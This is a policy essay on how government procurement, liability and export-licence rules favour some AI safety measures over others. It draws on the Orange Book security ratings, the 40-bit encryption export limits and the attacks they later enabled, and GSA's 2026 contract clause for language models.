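# How Procurement, Liability and Export Rules Shape Which AI Safety Measures Are Adopted

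## How a legal rule can favour one safety measure over another

An AI safety measure is anything a developer or user of an AI system does to make harm from the system less likely or less severe, such as testing a model before release or securing the computers that hold it. Developers take some measures on their own initiative and others because somebody with power over their income asks for them. Much of that power belongs to government purchasing offices, courts that hear claims for damages, and agencies that license exports, all of which are far older than AI.

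A procurement rule governs what a government may buy and on what terms. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad, or to give a foreign national access to it. Lawmakers are now also adding statutes written for AI. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers.

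Procurement, liability and export rules change what a developer gains or loses by taking a safety measure, by more for some measures than for others. A purchasing officer, for example, can ask for a log file and open it, but has no ready way to judge whether a year of research has made a model more honest. A rule can therefore push developers towards some measures without encouraging others, regardless of how each affects risk. This tendency is called institutional selection, and how strong it is and whether it does any damage are empirical questions.

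### The kinds of safety measure

- Capability testing means finding out what a model can do before outsiders find out. A developer might set a new model loose on a dummy computer network and count how many of the machines it breaks into.
- A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Someone asks for steps to culture a pathogen, and the classifier stops the request before the main model replies.
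- A use restriction is a supplier's limit, in the contract or in the software, on what customers may do with the system. Terms of service that forbid tracking people by their faces are an example.
- Information security protects the model itself, above all its weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. A developer might require two employees to approve every copy.
- Logging keeps a record of what a system did, and an incident report tells a customer or an authority that something went wrong. An AI agent that pays a company's invoices writes each payment to a file; when it pays the wrong account, the developer notifies the company within a day.
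- In a third-party audit an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. It might pick ten past releases and look for the test report that the developer's policy promised for each.
- Alignment research tries to make models pursue the aims that their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to explain a model's answers from its internal computations. A team might look for an internal signal that accompanies false answers, then check whether suppressing it makes the model more truthful.
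- Pausing means stopping training or holding back a release, for instance until the developer has built security to match a dangerous skill that turned up in testing.

These measures differ in what an outsider can inspect. An official can read a contract clause in minutes, or test a classifier by running a hundred forbidden questions through it. Research produces papers whose worth specialists dispute. A pause produces nothing to inspect, and outsiders cannot tell it from an ordinary delay unless the developer announces it.

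### Purchases, injuries and transfers

| | Procurement | Liability | Export licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it in motion | A government body wants to buy something | Someone suffers an injury and sues | A firm wants to send a controlled item or technology abroad, or to share it with a foreign national |
| Who decides | A contracting officer, with technical and legal advisers | A judge or jury | A licensing officer, often after consulting other departments |
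| What evidence that person can read | Bids, certificates, demonstrations, contract terms | Internal documents, testimony, expert witnesses | The application, technical specifications, statements about the end user |
| What is at stake | The contract, and often later ones | Damages, legal costs, sometimes a court order | A foreign market, and penalties for transfers without a licence |

Legal rules also differ in timing. LawAI separates interventions that prevent harm from those that respond to it, and counts licensing and pre-release testing as preventive. Liability belongs to both groups. Courts award compensation after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying it gives firms a reason to take care beforehand.

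In one respect, liability reaches further than procurement or export rules, because a plaintiff can point to any precaution the firm left out, including one that no regulator had thought of. A court can also compel the firm to hand over internal documents that a purchasing officer would never see. But this requires someone to sue, and LawAI notes that people who cannot afford a lawyer often do not, nor do large groups whose members each lose too little to justify a case. Psychological harm is also hard to prove, because the company that runs a chatbot often holds the only data on how people used it, and many other things affect a person's state of mind. A measure that protects people who will never win in court therefore saves the firm little in damages, however much good it does. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no more financial reason to prevent a catastrophe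 with damages of ten times its assets than one with damages equal to its assets.

### Four conditions

A rule favours a safety measure when its legal trigger covers the measure, an official can check the measure, the rule gives credit for it, and the party bound by the rule controls it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

Which safety measures a legal rule favours depends partly on what activity triggers the rule. An export licence for a computer chip can carry conditions on where the chip goes, but it does not cover a model that a domestic firm trains and sells at home, so safety work on that model is irrelevant to the licence. A statute can avoid this problem by naming the measures it requires, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do with published safety frameworks and incident reports.

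Whether a safety measure can be checked depends as much on the official as on the measure. A contracting officer with no technical staff can confirm that a document exists, while one with access to a testing laboratory can also find out whether a classifier works. A government can therefore widen the set of measures its rules favour by hiring technical staff, without changing the rules.

It is easy to overlook whether a rule gives firms credit for a safety measure. Suppose a tender (a formal invitation to bid) sets minimum security terms and awards the contract to the cheapest bidder that meets them. A bidder that far exceeds the minimum gains no advantage, even if an official can verify that it does. A safe harbour is a legal rule that gives credit explicitly, by protecting a firm from some liability if it has taken stated steps. The firm then has a reason to take each of those steps for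 the protection alone.

The firm that signs a government contract is often a reseller, or an integrator that builds its product on another company's model, so it can restrict its own staff's access but cannot retrain the model or read the developer's internal logs. If a contract requires either of those, the firm will have to negotiate with the developer, or a different firm will bid instead.

None of the four conditions concerns how well the measure works. Checkable measures may also be the effective ones, in which case selecting for them does good. The worry applies when a rule favours a checkable measure over a more effective one.

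### A decision rule

One can put the firm's side of this in a single line. A firm adopts a measure when

b + s·v > c

Here b is the benefit the firm would get from the measure without any rule, such as fewer crashes or happier customers. The stake that the rule controls, such as the profit on a contract, is s. The term v is how much the measure changes the firm's chance of winning or keeping that stake, and c is the cost of the measure. Each of the four conditions affects one of these terms. If the trigger does not reach the measure, s is zero because the rule puts no stake on it. If no official can check the measure, or the rule gives no credit for it, v is at or near zero. If the firm does not control the measure, c is prohibitive.

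Suppose a developer is bidding for a government contract that would earn it a $20 million profit. It can add detailed logging to its system or fund a research programme that would make the model less likely to behave dangerously. All the numbers in this example are invented and, except for v, are in millions of dollars.

| | Logging | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit, b | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Change in the chance of winning, v | 0.10 | 0.01 |
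| Expected gain from the rule, s·v | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Total, b + s·v | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Cost, c | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Harm to other people that it prevents | 1 | 10 |

Without the tender the firm would do neither, since b is less than c in both columns. With it, the firm builds the logging but doesn't do the research, even though the research would prevent ten times as much harm in total and more for each dollar spent (about $3.30, against $2 for logging). The outcome depends on v. The contracting officer can open a log, so logging raises the firm's chance of winning by ten percentage points, while the research raises it by one.

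A larger contract would make the research worthwhile for the firm only if it brought in more than $200 million. At a profit of $40 million, the research is worth $1.4 million to the firm, less than half its cost. Someone who could verify the research would make it worthwhile without a larger contract, because at the original stake any v above 0.10 is enough.

The value of v can also be negative. If a buyer dislikes a use restriction, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, the stake counts against the measure. Liability can also count against testing, because a test report that records a danger may become the plaintiff's best evidence in court.

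### When rewarded work crowds out other work

The calculations so far treat each measure separately, but if the same engineers could work on either of two measures, rewarding one can draw effort away from the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with an employer who cannot observe effort directly and pays a worker by results, although some of the worker's tasks have no measurable result. The paper's example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the proposal expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speech and writing.

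Let α be the pay per unit of measured result in the tested skills. The best value for the employer is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on the tested and untested skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task becomes harder for the teacher as effort on that task rises, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. The numerator determines the sign of the best reward, α, and the denominator, which accounts for the teacher's aversion to risk (r) and the noise in the test (σ²), only scales it. An extra unit of effort on the tested skills is worth B₁, but it displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on the untested skills, each worth B₂. If the displaced effort is worth more than B₁, the best α is negative, and the employer should discourage effort on the tested skills even though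 it values that effort. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher than it would otherwise be.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, the efficient contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus, however small, would make the contractor focus entirely on the deadline. The proof assumes that people do some work without a specific reward, until it stops being agreeable. In the decision rule, b plays the role of this assumption. A developer does some unrewarded safety work because it wants to, and a badly placed reward can displace that work.

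A tender can lead a firm to drop a safety measure for one that prevents less harm. In a variant of the invented example, a smaller research programme costs the firm 0.8, brings it a benefit of 1.0 and prevents 3 of harm to others. The firm would run this programme without any rule. But if only one team is available for either the research or the logging, the tender changes the firm's choice. With the tender open, the research nets the firm 0.4 (1.0 plus 0.2, less 0.8) and the logging nets 1.6, so the firm moves the team to the logging. Although logging is a good measure, the tender has made things worse, because the logging prevents only 1 of harm and the research would have prevented 3.

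It is uncertain how far Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies to AI developers. In the model, a single employer considers every part of the job when setting pay, whereas contracting officers, juries and licensing officers do not coordinate. Rewarding one kind of safety work also displaces another only if staff are limited, and a developer may be able to hire a second team. The two kinds of work need not compete either, since researchers can use good logs. The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite supports the model's logic, but it comes from ordinary business and not from regulated safety work. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own sales staff instead of independent agents.

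Two of their remedies have plausible counterparts in government policy. The first is to give measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable tasks to another. A government could similarly use purchasing rules for logs and grants for alignment research. The second is to restrict competing activities outright, which they find makes most sense where performance is hard to measure.

### Adoption on paper

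The economists' model assumes that measured work is real work. But a body of sociological research suggests that organisations will often adopt a measure only on paper, announcing or documenting it without putting it into effective operation.

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends, mimetic pressure from copying others, and normative pressure from professions whose members carry the same ideas from job to job. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the theory. The New York public television station WNET relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington.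 Its consultants proposed a more top-down organisation that would make it look modern, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters. Copying is strongest under uncertainty, and AI safety is uncertain. A developer that does not know which measures work can at least adopt the ones its competitors use.

The US Civil Rights Act forbade employers to discriminate but did not clearly define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in 1992, according to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, that employers therefore had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. An employer can then set up an equal-opportunity office and a written policy, which look like compliance whether or not hiring changes. Edelman (2016) argues that judges came to defer to such symbolic structures, accepting the forms of compliance that firms had invented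 as the meaning of the law. A statute that requires "reasonable" precautions from an AI developer leaves similar room for measures that look like compliance whether or not they improve safety.

Outside checks do not necessarily close this gap. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that what people demand of audits fits poorly with what audits can do. Organisations also change themselves so that auditors have something to inspect. Power uses value-for-money audits in the public sector as an example. These promised to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to look at measurable outputs and cost, according to a summary of his findings in a case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. In a later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power accepts that auditing can add value as well as undermine it.

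The decision rule leads to the same expectation, though more crudely. Suppose that a written logging policy costs the bidder $50,000 and that the contracting officer reads the policy but never asks for a log. The policy alone then brings the full $2.0 million in expected profit, or $1.95 million after its cost, compared with a net $1.6 million for logging that runs. A firm that cares only about the contract will write the policy without running the logging. Whether real firms do so depends on b and on how likely they think it is that someone will eventually check the logs.

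### Testing the claim

If a rule and a measure appear in the same year, this is weak evidence that the rule led firms to adopt the measure. Firms might have adopted it anyway because it became cheap or the technology became ready, both of which lower c. Or b might have risen because paying customers wanted the measure, it made for good publicity, or staff believed in it and would have left without it. Each of these explanations would produce a different pattern from selection by a rule. If falling cost is the cause, adoption should follow the price and appear in every market at about the same time. If customer demand is the cause, the measure should appear in private contracts that no public rule governs. Staff conviction is the most likely explanation where a developer adopted a measure early, at a loss, and without anyone asking for it. Publicity is the hardest to separate from the effect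 of a rule, because the scandal that frightens a company into adopting a measure often leads to the rule as well.

If a rule caused firms to adopt a safety measure, its text should come before the adoption, and the details of the measure should match the text. The match matters because the order of events can mislead in either direction. Firms read drafts and adopt measures before a law is in force, and legislators copy what leading firms already do. A rule that writes existing practice into law did not influence those firms' choice of measure, though it may still bind firms that had not yet adopted the practice.

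Comparing cases where a rule applies with cases where it doesn't gives better evidence, when such a comparison is possible. The same developer may sell to both a government and private companies, or in two countries with different laws. If it adopts a measure only where the rule applies, general cost and staff conviction are unlikely to explain the choice. But firms also copy each other, as DiMaggio and Powell describe, so a measure can spread from firms under a rule to firms outside it. A small difference between the two groups may therefore understate the rule's effect.

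The most revealing case is a rule that is withdrawn. If the firm then drops the measure, b alone was not enough to cover the running cost. If the firm keeps it, that does not show that it would have adopted the measure without the rule. Suppose that 0.45 of the 0.5 cost of logging went on building the system and 0.05 goes on running it. Once the system exists, its own benefit of 0.1 exceeds the running cost, so the firm will keep a measure that it would never have started. Most rules on AI are too new for anyone to have seen this happen, but computer security has a record that goes back decades.

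## Two precedents from computer security: government security ratings and encryption export licences

### A ladder of security ratings

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted to keep classified files on computers that people without a clearance also used. An expert panel had just told the Defense Department that no existing technology could do this safely. The department spent most of the 1970s paying researchers and contractors to build secure operating systems, then set out instead to grade commercial computer makers' products. Lipner, who reviewed the grading standard before publication and later managed a product that aimed for its top rating, recounts the change in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

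The department published the standard, formally the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in August 1983 and reissued it in December 1985. It became known as the Orange Book, after its cover. The descriptions below draw on the official summary of the standard's seven classes, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The last column gives the totals of Lipner's yearly counts, which include new versions of already rated products.

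| Class | What it required | Completed evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the class for products that failed | none listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security events, no access to data left over from deleted files | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
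| B2 | A formal security model and a carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

Up to C2, the owner of a file decided who else could read it. From B1 on, the system also compared the file's classification with the reader's clearance, and the owner could not override the result. From B2 on, developers also had to deal with covert channels, which are indirect ways for a program with access to secrets to signal to a program without it. For example, the first program might keep the processor busy until an agreed time, and the second could work out the message from when it was able to start.

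An A1 rating required proof about a system's design but not its code. Early drafts had a higher class that also covered code, but the department reduced it to a speculative section on what might one day lie beyond A1. The labour involved largely explains this change. Specialists on one early project verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, the 10,000-line core of SCOMP, the Honeywell system that earned the first A1 rating, would have taken one person between seven and twenty years.

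The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. A team from government and federally funded research centres reviewed each product and decided whether it qualified for the class the vendor wanted. Evaluation for the highest class, A1, could take years. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, won its A1 rating in 1991 after five years. For lower classes, vendors and evaluators argued over how to interpret the standard, including how far its login and auditing rules applied to machine-room operators, who had physical access to the computer and its printouts anyway.

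By the mid-1980s evaluators were also insisting on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the standard required little design documentation at those levels. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write them. According to Lipner, these documents served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the developers. Power describes this pattern in *The Audit Society*.

### C2 by '92

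The Orange Book's C2 rating was meant to be a first step. Vendors were expected to submit existing products at C2, add the labels and rules for B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military wanted. Staff at the evaluation centre called B1 "training wheels". But of the 20 evaluations completed by 1990, 12 were at C2, and only three products had reached B2 or above.

The government responded by creating demand for the low rating. The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared systems up to C2 if users had different rights to classified or sensitive information. The evaluation centre promoted the policy under the slogan "C2 by '92". An agency could grant itself a written exception if the change would cost too much, be technically unsound or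 delay operations. The policy also allowed for more protection where a risk assessment showed a need for it, but only C2 had a deadline.

Not enough rated products existed at first, so *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, a guideline for the Defense Department, offered a way to reach C2-level protection until a suitable evaluated product became available. Six or fewer evaluations were completed each year until 1993, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. The peak came after the July 1992 deadline, which would fit a slow evaluation process, though repeat evaluations of new versions also inflate the count. Lipner thinks the policy worked, partly because most vendors had their standard operating systems rated at C2, so an agency would have had trouble buying a commercial one without the rating.

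It is less clear that the policy changed what vendors built. In May 1982, more than a year before the standard was published, the evaluation centre's deputy director named three security add-ons for IBM mainframes, all already on the market, as candidates for C2. To that extent, the standard only reflected existing practice.

One of those three products provides better evidence of the standard's influence. IBM's RACF received only C1 in 1984, while its competitor ACF2 received C2. The evaluation records that Lipner found do not explain the difference, but discussions at the time centred on C2's requirement that a new file contain no data from previously deleted files. ACF2 enforced this, but IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the system down too much. The standard therefore required something that IBM would not otherwise have supplied, and IBM apparently received a lower grade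 for leaving it out.

### What buyers rewarded

*Computers at Risk* criticized the rating process in 1991 for not rewarding security that exceeded the Orange Book's requirements or met them in an unusual way. In terms of the four conditions, an evaluator could check such security but could not give credit for it. Banks cared more about the integrity of data than its secrecy, but a vendor that protected integrity especially well got the same C2 rating as one that did not.

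A rating could also apply to a configuration that few people used. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the seven classes explicitly dealt with standalone computers. In the summer of 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating that was valid only if the machine had no network connection and its floppy disk drives were disabled. An agency that bought Windows NT and connected it to a network was using a rated product in a way the rating did not cover.

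Ratings also failed to predict how well products would withstand attack. In the late 1990s a new industry of vulnerability finders began to publish flaws in commercial software. By then an international scheme, the Common Criteria, was replacing the Orange Book, though its evaluations at first worked in much the same way. According to Lipner, evaluated products held up no better than others. In 2014 the US body that ran the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems improved security too little to justify their cost, and it limited them to tests of specific features. This evidence suggests that government buyers mostly rewarded products for having a rating rather than for being more secure.

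DEC's VAX security kernel is the clearest sign of what they would not pay for. A security kernel is a small core of an operating system that checks every attempt to reach data. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, conceived one for its VAX machines in 1981 and aimed for an A1 rating. A research prototype was running by 1984, and the developers were confident that the finished product could earn the rating. Full field testing began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Potential users also objected that DEC, to save time, had left out support for Ethernet, the standard for office networks.

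DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the responsible manager, judged that the market would never repay the cost of bringing the product up to date, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Honeywell's experience supports Lipner, because the company sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even on them. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more market than B3, and the company settled for B3.

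### Cost and demand as a rival explanation

High costs and low demand can explain most of this story without any selection by a rule. The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, found that high development costs and a small expected market made secure systems look like a risk to vendors. Commercial customers had no clearances, so they did not use the clearance-based controls that began at B1. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, reports that government demand was also far too small to influence successful commercial vendors. The military had its own reasons for reluctance. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system built on the clearance model, users found it almost unworkable.

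This explanation accounts for much of what happened above B1, but it leaves out the government's effect on cost and demand. Government evaluation took years and raised a product's price, and by the time the product had its rating, cheaper unrated products had overtaken it. Agencies also published tenders with strong security requirements, then waived or weakened those requirements. A vendor that had seen this a few times would reasonably estimate that v, the effect of a better rating on its chance of winning, was close to zero.

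The Orange Book is therefore good evidence that vendors meet a rating at the cheapest level buyers accept. It is much weaker evidence that C2 displaced better systems, since there is little sign that anyone would have bought them without the policy. Those systems also may not have been better in practice, because the clearance model suited ordinary work so badly.

There is some evidence of crowding out, but it concerns research. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book drew much of the security research community into unproductive work, such as formal models of clearance-based access, and that its drawbacks appear to outweigh its benefits. This is one well-placed participant's judgment, and nobody can observe what the researchers would have done instead. He also credits the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security. The functions that C2 required are now common in operating systems,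 although he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

The C2 level lasted longer than the Orange Book. NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements for use under the Common Criteria, was also called the "C2 Protection Profile".

### Export licences and 40-bit keys

Export rules had made DEC's problem worse. The State Department restricted foreign sales of operating systems rated B3 or A1, even to close NATO allies, so a vendor that earned one of these ratings lost customers abroad. The department also controlled encryption exports, where the conflict between offering strong security and selling abroad affected far more people.

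Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. An eavesdropper can eventually read the message by trying every possible key, so its safety depends on the number of possible keys, which doubles with each extra bit of key length. In the early 1990s US law treated most encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed on quick approval for mass-market products that used either of two particular ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. The government deliberately kept this encryption weak so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign communications.

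A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The ratio is

2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

A computer that tests a billion keys per second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and roughly 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

When Netscape brought encryption to the web in the mid-1990s, it made two versions of its browser, one with 128-bit keys for the United States and one with 40-bit keys for export. Under the first widely used version of its protocol, the export browser also generated a 128-bit key, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted and kept only 40 secret. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, recovered one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Americans could get the 128-bit version by declaring that they were in the country, but many used the export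 version, which was easier to get.

Other firms also designed their products around the same 40-bit limit. In 1996, Lotus sold an international edition of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 bits of each key so that the NSA could recover them. The NSA then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while any other attacker had to guess all 64.

Cost and demand do not explain these designs. The same company sold the strong and the weak version at the same time, and generating 128 bits and then revealing 88 of them saved no computing power. Foreign customers had no reason to prefer the weaker product. The limit also came before the browsers, and the browsers matched it exactly. This is a much cleaner test of institutional selection than the Orange Book because one firm sold to two markets and the rule applied to only one of them. A licensing officer could check key length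 by reading a specification, and a firm that offered more protection than the limit allowed lost its quick approval.

The government loosened the limits in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department and let firms export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. Browser makers then supplied strong encryption abroad too, as one would expect if the limits had been holding them back.

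### Weak keys fifteen years later

Servers were slower to change. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by choosing an encryption method from a list that both support. In the 1990s those lists included "export-grade" methods, so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. These methods limited message keys to 40 bits and the public keys used to agree on a secret to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than message keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of guessing. By 1999, researchers had factored a 512-bit key of the most common type, RSA. Valenta and colleagues (2016), in *Factoring as a Service*, did it in under four hours on rented computers for $75.

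In 2015 two groups of researchers found that attackers could force modern browsers back onto these old methods. Beurdouche and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, described the first attack, FREAK. It requires someone who can intercept the traffic, for instance on a public wireless network, and works as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request in transit so that it asks for the export-grade version.
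3. The server, which still supports it, replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser never asked for such a key, but a bug makes it accept one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything that follows.

Many servers kept the same 512-bit key until they were restarted, which made the last step easier because an attacker could factor the key once and use it for days. Scans by University of Michigan researchers in March 2015 found that 26.3% of web servers offering encrypted connections accepted export-grade RSA, as did 36.7% of those with a certificate that browsers trusted.

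*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian and colleagues, 2015) described the second attack, Logjam, which targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a bug in one company's browser. The server's signature did not cover the choice of method, so the browser could not detect that an attacker had changed it. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that this exposed about 7% of the top million sites.

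These are shares of servers that would have accepted a weak key, not of servers that were attacked, and neither paper measured harm to users. The export limits were only one of several causes. FREAK depended on a browser bug, Logjam depended on a mistake in the protocol, and both depended on server operators who had not looked at their settings for years. But without the export limits, there would have been no export-grade methods for an attacker to exploit.

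Supporting the old methods made sense for a few years after 2000, while people abroad still used old browsers. After that, the methods remained mainly because server software enabled them by default and operators who left them on saw no problems. Like the logging in the first section's example, they took almost no effort to keep. The relaxation of 2000 let firms use strong encryption without giving operators a reason to remove the weak kind. The engineers who maintain the protocol forbade export-grade methods in a new version in 2006, but servers kept accepting connections under the older versions. After Logjam, the major browser makers began to reject short Diffie-Hellman keys, so operators who offered nothing longer risked losing visitors.

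## The US civilian buyer: the contract clause for language models

Federal agencies buy much of their software through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government. In 2026 GSA wrote a clause for purchases of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. The clause is number 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation, the GSAR. GSA published drafts on 6 March and 17 June, issued the clause on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October. Comparing the drafts with the issued clause shows which safety measures GSA wanted at first and which it kept after suppliers objected.

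GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency change contract terms now and go through formal rulemaking later. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) requires contracting officers to use a deviation's new text in tenders that open on or after its effective date, and lets them add the text to an existing contract if the contractor gets something in return.

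### Three White House memos

Much of the clause turns instructions to agencies into duties for suppliers. The instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Under its April 2025 memo M-25-21, an agency must test an AI system, assess its likely impact and arrange human oversight before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies need suppliers' help to do this, so the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to provide information for the impact assessment and a way for officials to intervene.

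A companion memo on buying, M-25-22, tells agencies to stop suppliers from training on government data without consent, avoid depending on a single vendor and favour American AI. GSA issued its draft under this memo, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The third memo, issued in December 2025, implements a presidential order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It tells agencies to collect documents from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy and a system card, which describes a model's tests and limits. It also advises them against demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data. This is sensible for ordinary purchases, because a contracting officer could not interpret the weights and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. But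 much interpretability research requires access to the weights, so a buyer who follows the advice can judge a model only by its answers and documentation.

### From March to September

GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The table below is based on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) for the June draft, and on FedScoop, Mondaq (2026), Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and MeriTalk for the final clause.

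| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Issued 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those where a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Refusals under the supplier's own policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No reported return |
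| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes stated in the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Same approach, with exceptions for some open models |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours | Same deadline | Same deadline, but only for incidents that may affect government data |
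| Weaker safety guardrails | Notice within 7 days | Same, with more time in emergencies | Notice within 7 days |
| Record of the system's steps | Summary of steps, with reasons for choosing between models | Summary of reasoning from input to output | Summary of recorded steps only |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity instead |
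| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Allowed at any time | Still allowed |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

### Refusals and lawful purposes

The March draft barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies" and let the government use them for any lawful purpose. A health agency preparing for an epidemic might lawfully ask how to culture a pathogen. If the developer's safety classifier blocked the question, the contractor would apparently have been in breach, because the developer runs the classifier by choice. A contract term against using facial recognition to track people would also have conflicted with the draft wherever such tracking was legal.

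The draft added that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Refusals learned in training were therefore probably exempt, while a separate classifier or usage policy was not. In the decision rule, v would have been negative for classifiers and use restrictions and close to zero for trained refusals. This distinction reflects how easily a supplier can switch off a measure for one customer and has little to do with how much harm the measure prevents.

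The March terms have a reasonable justification. Agencies answer to Congress and the courts, and officials may fairly object to a private company deciding which lawful tasks they can carry out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use centered on a similar objection. But the law permits many things that a developer has good reason to restrict, and a classifier cannot distinguish an official from someone using the official's stolen password.

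Both terms were gone by June. Jenner & Block, which had listed them among contractors' main practical concerns in March, found that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The government would therefore get the same product as other customers, including its guardrails. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Neither term seems to have returned in the final clause, though this is inferred from a lack of reports. FedScoop, Legal 500 and MeriTalk do not mention a return, and the terms had been so contentious that lawyers and the trade press would very likely have reported one.

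The clause still gives use restrictions only limited protection. As Mondaq notes, it continues to override all of a contractor's commercial agreements, so a supplier's terms of service don't apply where they conflict with it. The June draft allowed the government to suspend use of a model until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The government can now suspend use at any time, so an agency that finds a classifier irritating can stop using the product.

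The duty to report weakened guardrails discourages suppliers from removing them, since a supplier that removes one has to tell its customer. In March, the same document contained both this duty and the ban on refusals. A contractor could have had to remove a guardrail to comply with the ban and then report the removal to the government.

### Data and hosting

The rules on government data, mainly what officials enter into the system and what it produces for them, changed least. Suppliers may not use this data to train or improve models without authorisation, must keep it logically separate from other customers' data and must delete it when the contract ends. Legal 500 reports that, under the final clause, suppliers must also delete backups and the weights of any model they fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency.

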